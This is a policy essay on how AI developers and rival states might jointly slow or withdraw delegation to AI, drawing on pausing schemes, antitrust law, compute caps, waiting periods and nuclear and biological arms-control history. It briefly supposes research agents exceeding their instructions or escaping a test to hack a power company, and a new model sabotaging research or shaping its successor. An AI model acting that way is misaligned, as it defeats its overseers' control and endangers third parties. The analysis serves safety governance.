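The developer that finds the danger doesn't fall behind by admitting it, because its rivals stop too. Each developer also has a reason to share safety techniques, since a failure at another company would halt its own work.

The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

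| Version | Who tests the models | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | Contracts between the auditor and each developer | The auditor |
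| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pauses least. A contract to pause is stronger, but a developer can choose to break it and pay the penalty. If the penalty is $1 billion and three more months of sales bring in $3 billion, the developer will probably keep selling, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They think a mutual auditor best balances what would help with what companies might accept, and that the law should eventually require pauses.

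Companies might abuse the scheme. The leading company could trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a company that has fallen behind could trigger one to catch up. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent testing, protection for whistleblowers and some secret test questions. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect.

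They also leave open which models count as "similar". When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, its researchers moved most of the affected computing to other models within a week. A pause that defines "similar" narrowly might likewise do little to slow research.

The scheme stops companies from building and releasing models, but it could easily be adapted to withdrawal, which limits what models may decide. If one company's research agents began to exceed their instructions, every company could stop using similar agents in its research until somebody knew why.

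### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and having a good purpose may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union names agreements that limit "technical development" among the anticompetitive agreements it prohibits. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, one among AI companies would be meant to increase safety, but it would still limit technical development.

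European law exempts an agreement between competitors if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission accepted an agreement in which the makers of most of Europe's washing machines stopped producing the least efficient models. A short waiting period, the same for every company, might also qualify if it left them free to compete on price. But companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions, and they risk a fine if they are wrong.

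Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the legal risk. Each developer could commit to pause without discussing it with the others, and an auditor could pass on the news of a failed test. Developers should also avoid restrictions on price or output from which they would profit, and not retaliate against companies that stay out. These precautions also weaken the scheme, because a company that can't ask what its rival intends will find it hard to be confident that the rival will stop.

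Using an intermediary doesn't guarantee safety from antitrust law either. In 2015 an American appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, even though it had a separate contract with each of them. An auditor that only reports test results runs much less legal risk than one that collects each company's promise to slow down if the others do.

The law was no clearer for AI companies in 2026. American regulators had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies to rely largely on court decisions. In September 2026 Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

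A legislature could grant a narrow exemption for safety agreements, as legislatures have done for other matters of public importance. It could also impose the limit itself, so that companies would be complying with a statute rather than making an agreement with each other.

### Liability and insurance

Amodei's November essay proposes that AI companies remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey an AI safety law. He doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives are misaligned.

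One reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent annual risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay at most $10 billion of it. It therefore has a reason to keep delegating even if withdrawing would cost much less than the expected harm.

The standard of reasonable care may also change with industry practice. If every developer lets agents run its experiments overnight, each can argue that this is normal. Courts don't have to accept this argument. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few other tugs had them. But a developer could reasonably doubt that a court would be so strict about a new technology.

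Insurance makes companies pay for risks before losses occur. An insurer might charge a retailer less if an employee has to approve large price cuts, which would offset part of the cost of taking that authority back from AI. This should work well for frequent, moderate losses, because the insurer can compare claims from different retailers. It has much less data for estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

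If an accident at an American nuclear reactor costs more than the reactor's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute. A similar pool for AI developers would deal with part of the problem by giving each a financial reason to object when another took too many risks. But the pool would have a limit, and the cost of a catastrophe could exceed it.

### Three calls for restraint in 2026

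*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees, asks the American government to back international work on methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, or specify what should trigger a slowdown or how long one should last. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, rather than a pause itself.

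This caution probably helped attract signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises the letter for separating preparation from action, which let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to act. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accuses the letter of playing down the danger and doubts that security measures or oversight could contain self-improving superintelligence.

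OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which supports the view that at least some developers are in an assurance game. But support was uneven. In a count that Mowshowitz cites, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, and xAI was conspicuously missing. Preparation is easy to endorse because it requires almost nothing of a company, whereas a single large developer that refuses to slow down could keep the penalty high for all the others.

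On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California went further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on frontier companies to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators wanted this alongside government action because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

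The statement leaves the pace and the penalties to the companies. A limit they negotiate jointly is also the kind of agreement most exposed to competition law, and the statement doesn't protect them from it. State legislators can't change the federal Sherman Act.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

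The accord has no legal force. It says that making these measures law may eventually make sense, but Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

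Better controls may reduce the harm from delegation, but none of the four layers limits how much a company delegates or how fast it develops new models. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so a competitor can't use them to judge whether it is safe to slow down. The companies could use the regular meetings to negotiate a matched withdrawal, but the president's approval would not exempt them from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which said officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to raise prices.

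### A waiting period that binds everyone

"Pacing" still has no agreed meaning, as Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Amodei's November essay makes it more definite with five principles for American law, several of which Lifland quotes at length:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
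- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

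Of the five, the waiting period most clearly takes authority back from AI, because for two or three months people and older models would have to do the research that the new model might have done. A company that waits alone loses part of its lead. If its nearest rival has to wait just as long, both companies' research slows, but the lead hardly changes.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. Amodei hopes for more time than that, and argues in his September essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

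The principles are only an outline for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled but could advance after Democrats take control of Congress in January. The White House may still resist. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum, so that states could set stricter rules in most areas.

### A cap on research computing

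*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research to make AI more capable. The company in the paper's example uses 64 per cent, so it would have to cut that share by about three-quarters. Each company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

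They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year, several times as long as the estimated delays from a 60-day wait. All these figures come from the same forecasting group or its model, so they could share the same mistakes.

Companies can sell the computing they no longer use for research. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent under a slightly looser limit. A waiting period doesn't free any chips this way, but it leaves the company's research budget intact.

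A cap doesn't take authority away from AI, because the newest model can still design experiments from its first day. Researchers with few chips may rely on it even more to choose which experiments to run. A waiting period gives people time to discover whether a new model would sabotage their research or shape its successor to suit itself, before it can do either.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares limits on computing with a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The age rule allows faster progress at first but slows it more later, when AI would otherwise be doing most of the research. The group considers time gained in that later period more valuable, because the period is more dangerous and because more capable AI can help with safety research.

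Both rules depend on how auditors classify the work. Under a cap, they have to separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, and many experiments do both. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving some computing for safety research and requiring companies to publish nearly all the results. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then be sharing that research with its rivals. The group also proposes barring companies from buying AI-generated training data or training on data from their customers' use, since either could move research outside the cap.

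With a waiting period, auditors have to decide which uses of a new model count as AI research. This seems somewhat easier than auditing a cap, at least if the law makes few exceptions. A government should prefer the waiting period if it mainly fears untested models running research, and the cap if it mainly wants time.

### Who might gain from a common limit

Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. The criticism has some basis, since regulators depend on the companies for expertise, and Alaga and Schuett expected developers to lobby for weaker rules. But the accord that Sacks welcomed gives six companies even more influence by letting them meet to write their own standards.

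Capture is most likely when rules depend on judgement. A company can argue for months about whether its safeguards are adequate, but a 90-day wait or a 15 per cent cap leaves less to argue about. Fixed limits also give a government less opportunity to punish a company it dislikes, which matters after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for limiting computing rather than judging risk case by case.

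Small firms would find the same paperwork harder to afford. A $50 million annual audit would take half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, but a thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This exemption protects small firms, but it could let a company just below the threshold use the newest models in its research without waiting and then overtake the leaders. The law would need to cover such a company before it caught up.

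A percentage cap instead favors larger companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, while one with 100,000 could use only 15,000. The smaller company would stay behind and might not have enough customers to keep the rest of its chips busy.

Some critics doubt the motives of companies that call for restraint. After Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Willison (2026) quotes another critic, Jeremy Howard, who argues that the company with the best model should not be allowed to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard opposes slowing AI down, but thinks that people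 who want a slowdown should accept this.

Howard's rule would test a leader's sincerity. Contrary to Howard's claim, it would not stop the frontier from advancing, because the second-best company could use the best model to build a better one. The ban would then apply to that company, and the former leader could use the new model to overtake it. A waiting period for every company avoids this, but it also protects the leader's position, so a leader's support for it is weak evidence of sincerity.

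A company can profit from a limit that the public also needs. But an arrangement that suits every seller can also hurt customers, as it did at the German petrol stations, where drivers paid higher prices. Regulators could therefore check whether prices rise after a limit takes effect, and keep companies free to compete for customers. They should be more suspicious of a company that supports only the limits it already meets.

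The last objection is that the work would move abroad. Building a large data centre in another country takes much longer than a 90-day wait, so few companies would do it for that reason alone. But a developer can rent chips abroad without moving its staff, so an effective law would have to cover everything a company does to improve its models, wherever the chips are, and apply to any developer that wants to sell its models in the country. Friendly governments could adopt the same limit, so that a company would gain nothing by moving between them. The limit would still not apply to a developer that neither operates nor sells in any of those countries.

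## Getting rival states to withdraw together

A government can make every AI company in its market wait 90 days, but it can't make laws for a rival state. States that want to withdraw together have to rely on promises, example or threats, and no court can fine a state that cheats. The United States went first in two Cold War cases, and the Soviet Union followed in one and cheated in the other.

### A withdrawal that the rival matched

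In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, for use on a battlefield or at sea. No treaty limited them. In August, Soviet hardliners held President Mikhail Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup, and officials in Washington began to worry about who would control the Soviet weapons if the country broke up.

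On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked Gorbachev to take similar steps but did not wait for an answer. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced very similar measures, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended in January 1992. The treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate.

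These exchanges, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, included no inspections, and either side could have reversed its steps. They worked mainly because each side had its own reasons to give up the weapons. The US Army had little use for shells that would explode over Germany when Soviet troops were already leaving Eastern Europe. Gorbachev had even more reason than Bush to fear that Soviet warheads would end up in the wrong hands. In terms of the retail example, both states were close to the point where withdrawing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

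The United States suffered no obvious harm for decades, because it had the world's strongest conventional forces. But Russia kept many more tactical weapons than the United States did, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fulfilled all its promises. They estimated that Russia had 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, compared with about 200 American ones. Since Russia began making nuclear threats over Ukraine, some American strategists have seen this imbalance as a harm caused by the 1991 withdrawals. If they are right, the harm took 30 years to appear.

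### A withdrawal that the rival exploited

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. Nixon's advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in war, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also feared that an American programme would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

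The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons for all members but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

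Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that Soviet scientists had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact given up all its biological weapons, but no Soviet inspector could confirm it. Inspections might therefore have helped the United States prove its compliance, as well as exposing Soviet cheating.

Even so, giving up its biological weapons seems to have done the United States little harm. A war might have exposed Americans to diseases for which they had no vaccine, but keeping the weapons would not have protected them. AI is different, because an army that takes automation out of its missile defences may lose protection it needs.

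Neither case involved inspections, so the lack of them can't explain why the results were so different. Soviet leaders feared their own weapons in 1991, whereas in the 1970s the Soviet military wanted its weapons and could easily hide them in ordinary laboratories. Delegation to AI is probably at least as easy to hide, since the same drone can wait for approval or act without it, depending on its software. A state that hopes its rival will follow its example might therefore do best to begin with systems that the rival also fears, such as software that could respond to an attack before any leader knew about it.

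### What states have promised about AI

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made their most specific promise about AI authority in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and neither signed a treaty. The promise rules out a machine that decides to launch, but it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect attacks, analyse them and recommend a response. It also doesn't define control, so a president could approve the software's advice within seconds without breaking the promise.

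The United Nations has hosted talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified it make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

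*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text became weaker overnight. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, and on Friday afternoon the draft still proposed a "framework protocol". During the night this became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates were still discussing whether to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

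Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could draft it outside the existing talks and let willing states join, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they might well stay out of this one too. Without them, the treaty would mainly bind the states their rivals fear least, though it could still make autonomous weapons less respectable.

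In September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due in November. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". Neither defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. Before the summit, officials had also discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

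If an American company's research agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident, but only if someone answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call also takes minutes, so it may come too late to stop software from retaliating.

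| Step | What the states agreed | What it requires of them | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese statements, 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | To keep that decision with people, though nobody can enforce it | Let AI give warnings and recommend a launch |
| UN review conference, 2026 | To "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 | More talks | Use any autonomous weapon that existing law permits |
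| US and Chinese incident channel, 2026 | To set up a channel and hold a dialogue | To open the channel and attend | Delegate as much as they like |

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time has come for binding limits on military AI, partly because governments are still working out what they want from it. Companies, rather than governments, lead its development, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz see more promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation and don't require a state to give anything up. With measures like these, including the incident channel, states can keep delegating more safely, but they don't take any authority back from AI.

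### Why a state should want people in charge on the other side

A state can be safer when its enemy keeps people in control, even if its generals regard that decision as the enemy's problem. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov judged that the alarm was false. If the Soviet Union had let the satellites order a launch, the alarm could have led to a nuclear strike on the United States. Petrov's judgement protected Americans as much as it protected anyone in Moscow.

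Suppose an adversary's automatic launch system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of firing by mistake, and a system under human control has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Over 30 years, the other side's risk of facing a mistaken launch is about 3 per cent with the automatic system and 0.3 per cent with human control. Any missile defence would probably cost more to reduce the danger by as much.

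A state that accepts this argument has reason to make it safer for its adversary to keep humans in control. It could avoid threatening the adversary's leaders and command networks, since leaders who expect to die in the first few minutes of a war have a reason to automate retaliation. Removing such a threat doesn't always end the automation, though. The American missiles in West Germany that had worried the Soviet leadership when it built Perimeter were gone by 1991, under a treaty signed in 1987, but a Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

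The argument is weaker for ordinary weapons. An air force may prefer to face automated defences if it has learned how to fool them, and people also shoot down airliners by mistake. The argument also does not prove that a state should withdraw first, because a state gains from its rival's restraint whether or not it shows any itself, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But because each side values the other's restraint, each can offer its own in exchange.

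### A treaty to stop the building of superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a binding agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agreement would stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. It would put few limits on what existing systems may decide.

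The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
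- Smaller training runs would be free of restrictions.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is well below what companies were already using to train models. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

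The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. After a little over four years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²² operations what had taken 10²⁴, and escape monitoring altogether. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes a ban easier to enforce than it sounds.

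If a state broke the rules openly, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. The draft compares this with past interventions against states that broke arms control agreements. These measures would be hardest to apply to either of the two founders, since the other could not expect its help in enforcing them.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create powers that a government could abuse, though they consider racing to superintelligence a greater danger to freedom. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building.

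The ban on research would stop people from delegating the design of better AI to AI agents, but an army could still let today's systems choose targets, and a retailer could still let them set prices. The draft also assumes that governments act before anyone has trained an AI that can do much of the research itself. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, say would take more invasive measures. AI agents now do a good deal of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a treaty signed today would probably need some of those measures from the start.

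### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland and the AI Futures Project propose that the United States pause first and then negotiate, with the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues as one possible model. The United States would resume only if China insisted on racing, and it would then proceed slowly while trying to slow China down as well.

The order resembles Bush's in 1991, but a pause would be a stronger signal because it would stop work that the United States considers vital, whereas Bush gave up weapons that the country hardly needed. The United States would also lose much more from a pause if China did not respond.

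The fallback depends on the same lead that the pause uses up. If the United States is nine months ahead and pauses completely for six while China carries on, its lead will be only three months if the talks then fail. A Chinese government that wanted to race would therefore have a reason to prolong the talks until the lead was gone. The United States could set a deadline in advance, or continue its pause beyond the first month or two only if China paused as well. A deadline would limit the loss, but it might end talks that were about to succeed.

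Trying to slow China down could also make a later agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that the talks had been a way to gain time for sabotage.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of attack would keep states from trying to dominate the world through AI. If a state seemed close to succeeding, or to losing control of its AI, a rival would attack the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argue that it already describes relations between the major powers.

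A state would begin with spying, and could then secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting its data. It would next launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. After that it could bomb the data centres and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building underground would hardly protect the developer, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still get in.

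Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep such a standoff from turning into a war. States should say in advance what they would attack and how, agree not to fortify data centres, and build them far from cities. They should also let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. Unlike a voluntary halt, the threat of sabotage gives each state a reason to accept inspection.

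Deterrence is difficult when the prize is very large. Suppose a state would gain 100 if a project succeeds and lose 30 if rivals sabotage it. Going ahead is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 77 per cent likely to work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges but did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium.

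The threat of sabotage also has to be tied to something both sides can observe. A rival can see a data centre from space, but it can't see how much of the research inside is done by AI agents. If each rival resorts to sabotage whenever it becomes frightened enough, the most nervous government decides when sabotage begins. A threat meant to stop states from delegating research to AI may also encourage them to delegate cyberdefence, because a state that expects cyberattacks at any moment has a strong reason to let AI defend its networks without waiting for approval.

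The treaty and the threat of attack overlap. Scher and colleagues would eventually disrupt a project that broke the rules, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that states rarely have to attack. The main difference is that under a treaty, states would agree on the limits before anyone enforced them.

### Whether the American lead is long enough

If the United States could slow down by itself for as long as safety required, it would not need China's agreement. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that it roughly could, because Amodei hopes to make the risks "very small" and hardly mentions international coordination. Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

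Estimates of the American lead over China are fairly close together. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might need about six months to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. In November 2026 Amodei put the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. Nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models compare, and a Chinese laboratory may have better models than it has released.

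A slowdown uses up the lead less quickly if it also slows Chinese developers, many of whom learn from American models. Suppose each month of American delay costs them a fraction f of a month. The lead then covers a slowdown of

lead ÷ (1 − f).

| Share of the delay that also affects China (f) | Slowdown covered by a 6-month lead | Slowdown covered by a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 year |
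| Half | 1 year | 2 years |
| Four-fifths | 2.5 years | 5 years |

By these figures, the United States could gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for by acting alone only if its delay also slowed China considerably, or if something else, such as tighter export controls on chips, lengthened its lead. A 60-to-90-day waiting period is much more feasible, since even a six-month lead would just cover the estimated delay of up to five months.

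The two sides therefore disagree less about China's position than about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. If Lifland is right, no plausible American lead is long enough, and a slowdown has to include China. If Amodei is right, a domestic slowdown might be enough, but the margin would be so small that the theft of a single model could erase it. An American government that isn't sure who is right has good reason to start talking to China before it needs an agreement.

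### How agreements end

The 1987 treaty that removed the American missiles from West Germany banned a class of land-based missiles and lasted 32 years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Trump also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many as it liked. Suspected cheating and China's absence both weakened the treaty, which allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. The United States gave that notice and left in August 2019.

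An AI agreement might face a new competitor sooner. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries could delay this by refusing to sell it chips. If they failed, each would have to choose between stopping the newcomer and racing it, and either one's preparations for a race could look like cheating to the other.

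Members may also leave because of a neighbour that never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if they bordered a state that used such weapons.

Some agreements expire on a set date. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. A fixed term can make it easier for a state to sign, but every member also knows when the agreement will end and can start preparing beforehand.

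Most arms control treaties let a member leave after three to six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its vital interests. The notice gives the others time to respond, which is useful if the banned weapon takes years to build. But a state can return authority to an AI system in a day. Resuming development of new AI would take longer, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could do so quickly under their draft because its chips would still exist. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to start again, but everyone would also lose the AI services that run on those chips.

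A notice period also protects only against a state that leaves openly. In a breakout, a state secretly or suddenly resumes delegation after agreeing to stop. If nobody notices for eight months, it gains up to eight months on the states that kept the agreement, which is more than most estimates of the current American lead.

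## Checking that rivals have withdrawn

The sooner rivals notice a breakout, the less the cheat gains from it. Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 AI chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph it during construction. Withdrawing authority from AI is harder to check, because it changes who makes a decision through software and procedure. A pricing agent that waits for approval runs on the same computers as one that doesn't. An employee can turn on the approval requirement in seconds before an inspection and turn it off again afterwards.

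States have often agreed to limit weapons without inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that they provide no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate. Yet Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban includes any way to check compliance. But those weapons would win few battles, whereas delegating to AI may give a state that cheats a large advantage.

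A rival would need different methods to check how much computing power an actor uses, whether its AI models do AI research, and whether a person authorised a particular act, such as a drone strike.

### Counting chips and watching what they do

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory. Finding the chips already in use is harder. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers, and sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The inspectors would need continuous physical access, at least at first, to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

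A handful of chips isn't worth hunting for. An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 16 of them, the most that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored, would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, while 5,000 would take six days. A state might well manage to hide 5,000, because with cooling they would draw about 7 megawatts, no more than a large factory.

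A state could also hide forbidden work inside a data centre that inspectors already visit. If inspectors can estimate the total work of a 100,000-chip site only to within 5 per cent, 5,000 chips could be doing forbidden work without being detected.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself.

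| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace older chips | Some features are common, but cheats could probably get round them |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Research |
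| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Inspectors need their own secure computers | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and for a reward | Loyal accomplices keep quiet | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
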